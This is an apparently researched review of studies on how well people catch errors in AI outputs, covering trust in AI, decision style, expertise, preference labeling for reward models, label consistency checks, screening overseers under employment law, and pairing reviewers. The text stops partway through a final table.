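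Paying people for accuracy may have less effect on its own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when they were paid for accuracy and the advice was almost always wrong. The paper also concludes that stakes help determine whether AI advice replaces people's judgment or only informs it, so money may have had some effect. Saying "I don't know" is different from catching an error, but an overseer who can't admit uncertainty is unlikely to ask for a second opinion.

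### Attitudes to AI and guidance that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave let people choose whether to consult the AI. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw as saying that this differs from showing people an AI-generated answer. Shaw's argument is sound for studying everyday chatbot use. However, overseers receive the output whether or not they ask for it, so an experiment that always displays the AI's answer is closer to their work.

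In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were photographs of real people or synthetic images. Each face came with written guidance, which was right for half of the faces and wrong for the rest. Some participants read that the guidance came from an AI, and the others read that it came from humans.

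The AI group followed the guidance 76% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong, so its catch rate was 55%, far above the 20% in Study 1 of the chatbot experiments. The researchers had chosen faces that 64% to 84% of people judged correctly in earlier work, so most people can sort them fairly well without help. But in the puzzles, the faulty answer was also the one that people found tempting. Telling participants that the guidance came from humans made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how often they followed it.

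The definitions in Pearson and colleagues' paper imply that d' measures how well people told right guidance from wrong, and that c reflects how readily they followed guidance of either kind. The paper counts a correct judgment with right guidance as a hit and an incorrect judgment with wrong guidance as a false alarm, so in both cases the person followed the guidance. This interpretation is more useful for oversight than the paper's own description of d' as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones and c as a tendency to call faces real.

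People with more positive attitudes to AI had a lower d'. In the AI group, where d' averaged 0.87, it was 0.19 lower for each extra point on a five-point attitude scale. If c stayed the same, a one-point difference would lower the catch rate from about 55% to 51% and raise the false alarm rate from about 23% to 25%. The association was due to statements about the dangers of AI, such as finding it sinister, which the researchers scored in reverse. Agreement with statements about its benefits did not predict d'. The result may therefore reflect worried people checking the AI's guidance better, rather than enthusiasts checking it worse.

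The link did not appear among people who thought the guidance came from humans, although Pearson and colleagues do not report a direct test of the difference between the groups. If the difference is real, people who worry about AI are not simply better at spotting synthetic faces. Participants completed the attitude scale after judging the faces, so reverse causation is possible here too, though perhaps less likely than for trust in a particular chatbot, because the questions were about AI in general.

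In this experiment, attitudes were associated with sensitivity but not with the criterion. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, by contrast, more trusting people gained more from right answers and lost more from faulty ones, as would be expected if they simply accepted more answers. Poor sensitivity is harmful at any error rate, while a general readiness to accept answers does the least harm when the AI is usually right.

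Even an accurate measure of trust may not predict behaviour. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants received feedback showing that their adviser had been wrong four times in a row. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet it still persuaded them on 61% of final questions, which they had felt unsure about to begin with. An overseer may therefore know a system is unreliable and still accept its answer for lack of a better one.

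### Need for cognition since 2021

An earlier experiment had less favourable results for people who enjoy thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and explanations, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

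The researchers split participants at the median score for need for cognition. High scorers chose the best replacement 44% of the time overall, compared with 23% for low scorers. This advantage disappeared when the AI was wrong and simply displayed its suggestion with an explanation. The table shows each group's choices of which ingredient to remove in those cases.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
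|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 77% | 50% |
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 9% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 16% | 38% |

Buçinca and colleagues did not test the 27-point gap in following the AI, but it is more than three times its approximate standard error. People who enjoy thinking may have studied the AI's explanation more closely and built their answer on it. The low scorers followed the AI less mostly because they made mistakes of their own. They look like much better overseers if a catch means only rejecting a flawed suggestion, but the groups were equally bad if it also means finding the right answer. Without any AI, participants found the right ingredient in 49% of these meals, so the low accuracy was mostly due to the faulty suggestions.

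Buçinca and colleagues also tried three ways of making people think before they accepted a suggestion. Participants had to ask for it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. These changes raised the share of participants who found the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion, to 29% of high scorers and 26% of low scorers. Only the high scorers improved significantly at giving the complete answer, which included a suitable replacement, from 2% to 11%. Enjoying thinking seems to have helped mainly when the task prompted people to think.

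*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people have a lasting tendency to overrely on AI. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through sets of logical rules, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who accepted more of its poor suggestions in the first half of a session tended to accept more of them in the second half too. Some of this consistency may come from the form of the AI's help, which stayed the same throughout for many participants.

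Swaroop and colleagues found only marginal correlations between overreliance and the personality traits they measured with questionnaires. In one experiment, they also could not predict people's later overreliance from their first five minutes if those people had started without a timer and then had to work with one. A short record of how someone has handled wrong answers still seems more promising than a questionnaire for predicting whether they will accept later ones. Work-sample tests are based on the same idea.

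Newer results on need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, mostly point towards a small benefit. Across three of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the AI adviser persuaded people 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. This fell just short of significance after correction for the ten subscales they tested (p = 0.054), although the association with a related measure, the change in people's confidence, remained significant. Because the analysis combined right and wrong advice, it does not show whether people who scored higher were better at recognising bad advice.

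Other researchers have measured how much people use AI, with conflicting results. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people with a higher need for cognition left fewer answers to an AI, while trust in AI made no significant difference. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that optimism about AI predicted who used it for a task, but need for cognition did not. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither measured how well people catch errors. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, lasting differences between participants accounted for 82% of the remaining variation in how often they left answers to the AI. People therefore differ greatly in this habit, even if questionnaires explain little of the difference.

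### Knowledge and professional experience

Knowing a subject should help an overseer more than any general trait, because someone who knows the right answer can reject a wrong one without being suspicious. Jones and colleagues tested this by having people rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People who rated themselves higher gave more right answers before they talked to the adviser, so the ratings were informative, but these people were no harder to persuade. In probability, they were slightly easier to persuade, though one such result among several tests may be chance. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so few participants were real experts.

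People's confidence in a particular answer was a better predictor. Jones and colleagues estimated how often the AI persuaded people who disagreed with it, depending on how sure those people had been of their own answers.

| Confidence before the discussion | Resisted wrong advice after a right first answer | Resisted right advice after a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 17% |
| 90% | 40% | 23% |

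Unsure people gave way to good and bad advice about equally often. Confident people resisted both more often, but the increase was much larger for bad advice. However, confidence is an unreliable sign that someone is right. When Jones and colleagues asked difficult questions, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Results from professionals are also mixed. In brain scans, false AI findings misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. In the mammogram study, wrong suggestions greatly lowered the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists. The tasks may explain the difference, because an expert can dismiss an aneurysm that plainly isn't there, but the right category for an ambiguous mammogram is a matter of degree, so a suggestion can shift an already uncertain judgment. Recognising an error is also not enough, as shown by the radiology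 residents who categorised an image correctly but then managed the patient as the wrong AI estimate implied.

Pearson and colleagues describe research on expert fingerprint examiners using systems that search a database and rank the possible matches. The examiners wrongly declared more matches near the top of the list and missed more true ones further down. They had come to treat the ranking as evidence. Pearson and colleagues also cite a face-matching experiment in which people working with a simulated recognition system did worse than the system alone, because they overturned some of its correct answers and left its mistakes uncorrected.

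Experts may be especially likely to reject correct advice when they have already made up their minds. Swaroop and colleagues, citing a study by Fogliato and colleagues, warn that experts who work through a case first may then pay less attention to the AI's recommendation. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice was one of the methods that reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' study of online workers. With experts, it could raise both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, and the overall effect would depend on how often the AI is right.

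Professional skill can also fade. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which found signs that using AI can weaken doctors' performance when they later do colonoscopies without it. If so, a doctor who now works with AI every day may be worse at checking it than their years of experience suggest.

The table lists the main results on personal characteristics. Outcomes labeled "error-catching" depend specifically on how people responded to wrong answers, while those labeled "general acceptance" combine responses to right and wrong answers. Odds ratios are per standard deviation.

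| Characteristic | Study | Outcome | Effect | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Following a faulty answer | Odds ratio 3.47 | Error-catching |
| Trust in AI | Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | Following any answer | Odds ratio about 2.5 | General acceptance |
| Trust in AI | Shaw and Nave, pooled | Following a faulty answer instead of correcting it | Odds ratio 4.36 | Error-catching |
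| Fewer worries about AI | Pearson and colleagues, AI group | Telling right guidance from wrong (d') | 0.19 lower per scale point | Error-catching |
| Fluid intelligence | Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Following a faulty answer | Odds ratio 0.23 | Error-catching |
| Fluid intelligence | Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | Following any answer | Not significant | General acceptance |
| Fluid intelligence | Shaw and Nave, pooled | Following a faulty answer instead of correcting it | Odds ratio 0.37 | Error-catching |
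| Need for cognition | Buçinca and colleagues, plain explanations | Finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% of high scorers, 9% of low scorers | Error-catching |
| Need for cognition | Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Adopting the chatbot's answer after opening it | Not significant | General acceptance |
| Need for cognition | Shaw and Nave, pooled | Following a faulty answer instead of correcting it | Odds ratio 0.46 | Error-catching |
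| Need for cognition | Jones and colleagues | Giving way to right or wrong advice | 3.9 points less often per standard deviation | General acceptance |
| Self-rated expertise | Jones and colleagues | Giving way to right or wrong advice | Not significant overall | General acceptance |
| Professional experience | Aneurysm study | Resisting false AI findings | Very experienced readers did better | Error-catching |

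## Evidence from people who label training data

An error that a labeler misses in a training example may influence how a model answers many later questions, while one that a doctor misses in a discharge note affects one patient's record. Labelers can also make a thousand or more judgments in a few weeks, which is enough to measure one person's skill far better than an experiment that shows each participant four flawed answers.

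### How missed errors enter a model

Developers often train language models on preference labels. A labeler reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give the most common formula linking scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

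P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a 1-point lead gives 73% and a 2-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives the penalty for each comparison as −ln(P), where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. If labelers choose answer A in 71% of comparisons, the average penalty is lowest when A leads by ln(0.71/0.29), or 0.90 points. Often only one person labels each pair, so the reward model has to learn such splits from many similar pairs.

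Suppose one answer is sound and the other contains a flaw but reads better. Labelers who catch the flaw prefer the sound answer 95% of the time, and labelers who miss it prefer the sound answer only 35% of the time. If no labeler catches the flaw, the sound answer is preferred in 35% of comparisons, and each percentage point added to the catch rate raises that share by 0.6 points.

| Catch rate | Comparisons the sound answer wins | Lead of the sound answer in reward |
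|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 60% | 71% | 0.90 |
| 40% | 59% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 47% | −0.12 |

Below a catch rate of 25%, the reward model learns to favor the flawed answer. This threshold depends on how attractive the flawed answer is. If labelers who missed the flaw preferred the sound answer only 20% of the time, the catch rate would have to reach 40% for the reward model to favor the sound answer.

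Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem. If three labelers judge each pair and the majority decides, the sound answer's share rises from 71% to 80% when labelers catch 60% of errors, but falls from 47% to 46% when they catch 20%. Missed errors can reverse the result because they all favor the same answer, whereas inattentive labelers, who choose at random in Liu and colleagues' model, only pull it towards 50%.

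Decision style probably has a small effect by comparison. In the earlier example, which was based on tasks without AI, an overseer one standard deviation more reflective than average caught just under 72% of errors instead of 70%. If a whole pool of labelers improved by that much, the sound answer would win about 78% of comparisons instead of 77%.

Also, when labelers compare two answers, being suspicious in general doesn't help them pick the sound one, because they can't reject both. The result depends on how well they tell sound answers from flawed ones (sensitivity, d'), not on how readily they reject answers (the criterion, c). In the phishing thesis, people with a more rational style rejected more phishing and legitimate emails alike, but were no better at telling them apart. A style with that effect would not improve preference labels, though it would matter if labelers rated answers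 one at a time.

Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by flipping some labels in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 training pairs. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered the reward model's accuracy on unflipped test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved with about 16% of labels wrong for a model with 86 million parameters and about 33% for one with 2 billion, though both models are tiny by current standards.

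The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Missed errors probably resemble the more damaging flips, since labelers are most likely to miss a flaw when the two answers look about equally good. A company might not notice the damage, because its test labels would usually come from the same people as its training labels, and both would contain the errors those people tend to miss.

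### Mistakes and differences of taste

Labelers can be compared on how well they catch errors only when the answers they judge can be wrong, as with a sum, a date or a piece of code. A labeler who prefers the wrong version because it looks right has made a mistake. Neither labeler is mistaken when one prefers a brief answer and the other prefers a warm one.

Many comparisons between AI answers involve both accuracy and taste. Suppose one answer to a legal question is friendlier but gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. A labeler who picks it may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and cared more about tone, and the choice alone doesn't show which. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend asking separately about specific qualities such as accuracy and completeness, which would make missed errors easier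 to identify.

Judgments of harm are especially hard to mark as right or wrong. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Many were borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated people tended to give lower ones. The researchers treat such disagreement as information about people's values rather than noise. A developer who kept only the labelers who agreed with the majority would lose that information.

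Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded the same texts independently and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On one task, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 after they rewrote the coding rules. Before the rewrite, an employer could easily have mistaken disagreement caused by vague rules for poor work.

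Developers now train reasoning models on tasks that a program can check. If programs check more of the arithmetic and code, a larger share of human labels will concern taste and values, where a "catch rate" has no clear meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human preference data remains essential where judgments are contested. Labelers would also still need to catch factual errors in long answers that no program can verify.

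### Personal characteristics and label quality

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 American adults, each of whom decided whether 20 texts were about a given topic. People who often followed the news agreed with the three student coders about 6 percentage points more than other people, and people with a degree agreed about 5 points more than those without one. These gaps shrank to 2 and 3 points and were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. Political knowledge and time spent on the survey did not reliably predict agreement either.

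This is evidence against large effects of the measured characteristics, but the data are still compatible with differences of several percentage points. Each person's score came from only 20 texts. The test of political knowledge was a single question that 90% answered correctly, so it could hardly separate good coders from bad ones. Agreeing with the students also doesn't mean a coder was right, since the students' agreement with one another was low (alpha below 0.4) on half of the 14 tasks.

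The instructions had a clearer effect. With the rewritten instructions, two randomly chosen members of the public would disagree about a text 29% of the time, down from about 42%. The public's agreement with the student coders rose from 60% to 66%, but the change was not significant.

Other studies did find differences between people. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 459 people answered questions about passages of text. The task was largely objective, but accuracy still varied with people's backgrounds, and those with graduate degrees did better. Education may matter more when the work depends on reading comprehension than when it depends on applying an ambiguous rule.

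*Bias in the Loop* (2025) is closer to AI oversight because its labelers corrected AI suggestions. Labelers with more negative attitudes toward AI made more corrections, including unnecessary ones, but were more accurate overall because they let fewer wrong suggestions through. More than half of the labelers didn't complete the attitude survey, so the result may not hold for the whole group. General suspicion could also produce this result if many of the suggestions were wrong. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

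In PluriHarms, raters' traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when interactions between traits were included, while characteristics of the requests explained 27%. The researchers note that the design limits how much traits could explain, because most of the variation was between requests. Even when a trait predicts severe ratings, that does not show which raters made errors.

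### Inconsistent labels

A labeler who judges the same thing very differently on two occasions gives a developer little to learn from, even when the question has no right answer. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers from 1 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

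In another case, more relevant to catching errors, the AI had merely repeated the user's words, and the same person scored this failure 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. The person apparently noticed the fault once and missed or excused it the other time, which a lasting decision style can't explain by itself. The researchers chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how common such lapses are.

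Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether removing inconsistent raters would change group verdicts. They used PluriHarms, where the labels are harm ratings rather than choices between answers. For each rater, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. They simulated panels of five raters and set the line between harmful and harmless at a score of 50.

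The paper's main text reports that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, verdicts changed on only 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when panels came from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the main text may have combined the two. Based on the appendix, 11.3% is the better estimate of how often filtering changes the verdict.

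The reversals may not be corrections. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering made the panels stricter, and there is no independent standard to show that stricter ratings were better. The consistency measure may also penalize careful raters. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and dangerous requests on similar themes, so a rater who scored each request on its details could look less consistent than one who gave every request about self-harm a high score.

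Age, education, politics and three broad psychological factors explained almost none of the differences between raters in consistency. The psychological questionnaires covered values, moral judgment, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI, but not decision style.

### Labelers who defended a choice they had not made

Wu had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of answers, as in an ordinary labeling task, and then explain some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per worker, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the worker wrote a justification without saying that anything was wrong.

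In one example, the worker chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

Workers had to notice that the page misreported their own choice, with the two answers no longer side by side, so the 91% figure is not the rate at which labelers miss errors in AI answers. Some may also have noticed without objecting, since nine people who had let all four swaps pass described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Still, if labelers will defend either answer, a written justification is weak evidence that they chose carefully.

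The experiment also provides slight evidence of lasting differences between people. If everyone had the same 9% chance of reporting a swap, about 34 of the 50 would have reported none. In fact, 39 reported none, so the reports came from somewhat fewer people than expected, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

There is stronger evidence that labelers have lasting habits of some kind. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each judgment. One chose "neutral" most often, and another wrote the longest explanations. A classifier identified the writer from a single judgment and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When given 50 from the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

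Chen and colleagues treat all four people's judgments as valid, so their result is about recognisable habits of judging and writing, not skill. It suggests that researchers need dozens of judgments per person to see a habit clearly.

### How projects choose and monitor labelers

Projects usually select labelers by their background and by how they do on a sample of the work. For example, *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) recruited native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree and gave them a trial task with immediate feedback. Those who got at least half of it right could continue. In *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023), a pilot study with 20 participants, two short tests predicted with 80% accuracy who would label emotions reliably.

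*Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* (2026) recruited 25 graduate students in psychology and cognitive science. They practiced on 50 items with agreed answers, and the researchers refined the instructions until the students' agreement reached a set level. Three students then labeled each real item. The researchers accepted a label if at least two students agreed and discarded the item if all three differed. This rule suits tasks with an agreed answer, but on questions of taste it would discard the items that divide people most.

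Once labeling is under way, a company can check labelers' work by having an expert label some of the same items. Liu and colleagues call this the usual method in industry, but it works poorly when people are divided over which answer is better. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a careful labeler and a careful expert picked at random from that population would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a labeler flipping a coin would agree with the expert 50% of the time. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues analysed, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per person to distinguish careful from careless labelers with reasonable confidence. Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time with the labels in the dataset that Wu later used.

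Repeating items avoids differences of taste between labelers and experts. If a labeler works carefully on a share η of items and guesses on the rest, Liu and colleagues' formula for the chance of giving the same label twice is

agreement = ½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

where δ allows for careful labelers who sometimes change their minds. If δ is 0.10, a labeler who is careful 95% of the time should repeat about 93% of labels, and one who is careful 80% of the time should repeat 86%. Distinguishing these two people reliably would take about 140 repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, the margin of error is wide enough that a company could confidently identify only very erratic labelers.

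When the aim is to catch errors, a more serious weakness of consistency checks is that a labeler can be consistently wrong. A labeler who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug may choose the same fluent, wrong answer both times and get a perfect score. Planted checks, which are items with known answers mixed into the ordinary work, can reveal such mistakes. Their flaws have to be as subtle as the real ones, since an obviously absurd answer only tests whether the labeler is paying attention.

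### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have given the GDMS or the MDMQ to people who label AI training data and compared their scores with the errors they caught. The closest work concerns cognitive reflection, which is partly an ability rather than purely a style. *Cascading Biases* (2022) compared people's scores on cognitive reflection tests with signs of mental shortcuts in examples they wrote for a dataset, but these people were not checking an AI's answers.

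A company that already plants errors could fill this gap cheaply. If 2% of a labeler's 2,000 comparisons contained a known flaw, the company could count how many of those 40 flaws the labeler caught. Under the earlier assumptions, about 300 labelers would be enough to detect a true correlation of 0.20 between style and error-catching. Labelers would have little reason to exaggerate how rational they are if they completed the GDMS after being hired and managers couldn't see their answers.

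## Whether to screen or balance overseers by decision style

An employer could screen applicants by decision-making style, hiring only those whose scores suggest careful checking, or it could balance its pool by having people with different styles check the same outputs. Reflective people did slightly better than others in the tasks without AI, and a questionnaire takes only a few minutes, so even a small improvement might make screening worthwhile.

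### How much screening could gain

Personnel psychologists estimate the benefit of a selection test with a simple formula:

average gain = validity × selection intensity × spread

Validity is the correlation between test scores and performance, which here is the catch rate. The spread is the standard deviation of catch rates among applicants. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the average hire scores above the average applicant. If scores follow a normal distribution and the employer hires the top 30%, the intensity is 1.16.

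We have no direct measurement for AI errors, so the best available substitute is the correlation between reflective style and correct answers in tasks without AI, which is 0.11. If we also assume that overseers' catch rates have a spread of 20 percentage points, the gain is 0.11 × 1.16 × 20, or about 2.6 points. That would raise the average from 60 of every 100 flawed outputs caught to 62 or 63.

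A work-sample test has candidates do part of the job, in this case checking outputs that contain planted errors. With an assumed validity of 0.40, the same formula gives a gain of about 9 points. That assumption may be slightly high, because a 2005 meta-analysis by Roth, Bobko and McFarland found an average validity of about 0.33 for work-sample tests across many jobs, after correcting for unreliable performance ratings.

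The table compares an employer that can choose the top 30% of applicants with one that must take 90% of them (an intensity of about 0.19). All the gains assume a spread of 20 points and would be a quarter smaller with a spread of 15.

| Selection method | Validity | Gain from hiring the top 30% | Gain from hiring the top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style questionnaire, using the link with correct answers | 0.11 | 2.6 points | 0.4 points |
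| Style questionnaire, using the estimated link with job performance | 0.19 | 4.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Work-sample test, average across jobs | 0.33 | 7.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Work-sample test, assumed | 0.40 | 9.3 points | 1.6 points |

A hospital that struggles to fill its radiology posts can't turn away most applicants, so no selection test will help it much. It would gain more from changing how its radiologists work with the AI. A labeling company with thousands of applicants has more to gain from a good test.

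### A test of performance under AI advice

Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026), in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, developed something close to a work-sample test for overseers. They gave 780 employed adults in Türkiye 24 short workplace problems, such as choosing a supplier or planning stock. For each problem, participants read the evidence and made a first decision, then saw an AI's recommendation, judged its quality and made a final decision. The recommendation was right in 12 problems and wrong in the other 12.

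Participants made the right final decision on 11.4 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 5.66 problems, or about 24 percentage points. This standard deviation is close to the 20 points assumed above, although it describes overall accuracy rather than the catch rate. Half of the recommendations were right, so people could not score well just by rejecting everything.

Participants often rejected a wrong recommendation and then chose another wrong answer. They accepted only about a third of the wrong advice but made the right decision in just 40% to 45% of the problems where the AI was wrong, so this must have happened in roughly one in five of those problems. An employer therefore has to decide whether its overseers only need to flag errors or also need to correct them.

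Scores on Mizrak and colleagues' test correlated at 0.46 with reasoning ability, 0.44 with control of attention, and 0.25 with self-rated knowledge of AI. Trust in AI was uncorrelated with scores (−0.01), although it strongly predicted who followed faulty answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Both results could be right, because in a test with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, a trusting person may gain about as much from following the right ones as they lose from following the wrong ones. Mizrak and colleagues did not measure decision style, so their data can't show whether a style questionnaire would add anything.

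The test's correlation with a separate six-question measure of decision quality was 0.41, almost exactly the validity assumed for a work-sample test. But participants took both tests in the same session, and both consisted of workplace problems, so the correlation with errors caught over months of real work could well be lower. The researchers advise employers not to rely on the test alone for hiring, promotion or dismissal. They want other teams to repeat the results first, retest the same people and track how they perform in real work. They also found signs that scores might mean different things for people in operations jobs and people in planning jobs.

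The test also has practical drawbacks. Participants spent about 83 seconds on each problem, so it takes over half an hour. They took it online without supervision, and the researchers excluded 17 of the original 900 people for getting help from another AI. Job applicants would have a stronger motive to do the same.

### Small gains and the wrong kind of caution

Supporters of screening can reply that small effects add up. Mei and colleagues argue that even a modest effect of buckpassing on how often people consult an AI can matter a great deal if they use it often and it performs poorly. Suppose a team checks 10,000 outputs a year, of which 1,000 are flawed. Raising the share of errors caught by 2.6 percentage points would catch 26 more a year. If those errors were wrong drug doses, catching them would easily justify the cost of a questionnaire.

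With so many outputs to review, however, the team would also reject 90 more sound ones if the same screening raised the false alarm rate by one percentage point. The benefit of screening therefore depends on whether the questionnaire selects people who recognise errors or people who readily reject outputs.

The phishing thesis suggests that selecting for a rational style may favor people who flag more messages overall, both phishing and legitimate. If an employer had chosen the 30% of participants with the most rational style, their average catch rate would have been about 12 points higher than the whole group's, and their false alarm rate about 9 points higher.

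A readiness to reject AI advice is not always useful. Berger and colleagues modelled how it affects overall accuracy when a person and an AI disagree. If the two are equally accurate, a neutral attitude to the AI's advice works best. Otherwise, the person does better by accepting more of the advice when the AI is the more accurate of the two, and less when it isn't. If an employer screened for sceptics and later adopted a better model, their scepticism could become a handicap, though better sensitivity to AI errors would still help.

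Faking is a further reason to prefer a work-sample test, because an applicant can't pretend to find an error in an answer.

### Unequal effects and employment law

Screening by style would also exclude a larger share of some groups than of others. In the nutrition experiment, 23% of participants with a high-school education or less were high buckpassers, compared with 16% of the whole sample. Teenagers and young adults also tended to score higher than people over 35. Mei and colleagues cite research by Mann and colleagues that found higher buckpassing in East Asian samples, such as Japan and Hong Kong, than in samples from the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

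A small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in hiring rates. If two groups' averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations and 30% of the higher-scoring group pass the test, only about 20% of the other group will. No decision style significantly predicted accuracy in the nutrition experiment, so a buckpassing cut-off would disproportionately exclude young and less educated applicants without good evidence that they do the job worse. The difference in hiring rates might be defensible if the test strongly predicted who catches errors.

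In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, sex, national origin and some other characteristics. It applies to tests with unequal effects even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to the jobs.

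An employer whose test has such effects must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer can still lose if it refuses an alternative that would serve its purpose with less unequal effects. Guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978 treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of such effects. In the example above, the ratio is about 0.68, and any gap of more than about 0.18 standard deviations would put it below four-fifths. Employers can't solve the problem by setting different cut-offs for different ethnic groups, because Congress banned that in 1991.

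A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give cases about unequal effects low priority, but it did not repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue. However, Title VII generally protects employees, and many labelers work as independent contractors. The federal law on age discrimination protects only people aged 40 and over, so it would not cover a 22-year-old who failed a buckpassing test.

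European Union law gives young applicants more protection. Directive 2000/78 covers age discrimination against the young as well as the old, and related directives cover sex and ethnic origin. If a seemingly neutral test puts one of these groups at a particular disadvantage, an employer may use it only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU data protection law also requires employers to collect only the personal data they need. An AI system that evaluates applicants would normally count as high-risk under the AI Act.

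A validity of 0.11 would be a weak defence in either place, especially if the employer could have used a work-sample test instead. Work-sample tests can also have unequal effects, so an employer would need to check for them. But their relevance would be easier to show, because candidates would be tested on the same task they would do in the job, checking AI outputs.

### Pairing people with different styles

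Balancing avoids some of these problems because it doesn't treat any one style as the best. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Meissner and Keding advise firms to balance teams across their three kinds of executive: skeptics, interactors and delegators. They expect such teams to avoid decisions that are too risky or too cautious. They also suggest treating the AI as an extra team member, not as an authority, and asking an uninvolved colleague to point out problems.

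The advice is plausible, but their study did not test it, because each executive decided alone. To see what balancing might achieve, suppose that two overseers each catch 60% of flawed outputs and that an output is rejected if either objects. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%.

Misses are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. If the correlation between the two overseers' misses is r, then

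chance that both miss = 0.4² + r × 0.4 × 0.6

With r at 0.5, both miss 28% of errors, and the pair catches 72%.

The pair also combines both overseers' false alarms. If each overseer wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs and their mistakes are independent, the pair wrongly rejects 19% of sound outputs. The table applies these figures to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. It also includes a three-person panel that rejects an output only if at least two members object.

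| Arrangement | Flawed outputs caught (of 100) | Sound outputs rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 60 | 90 |
| Two, either can reject, independent mistakes | 84 | 171 |
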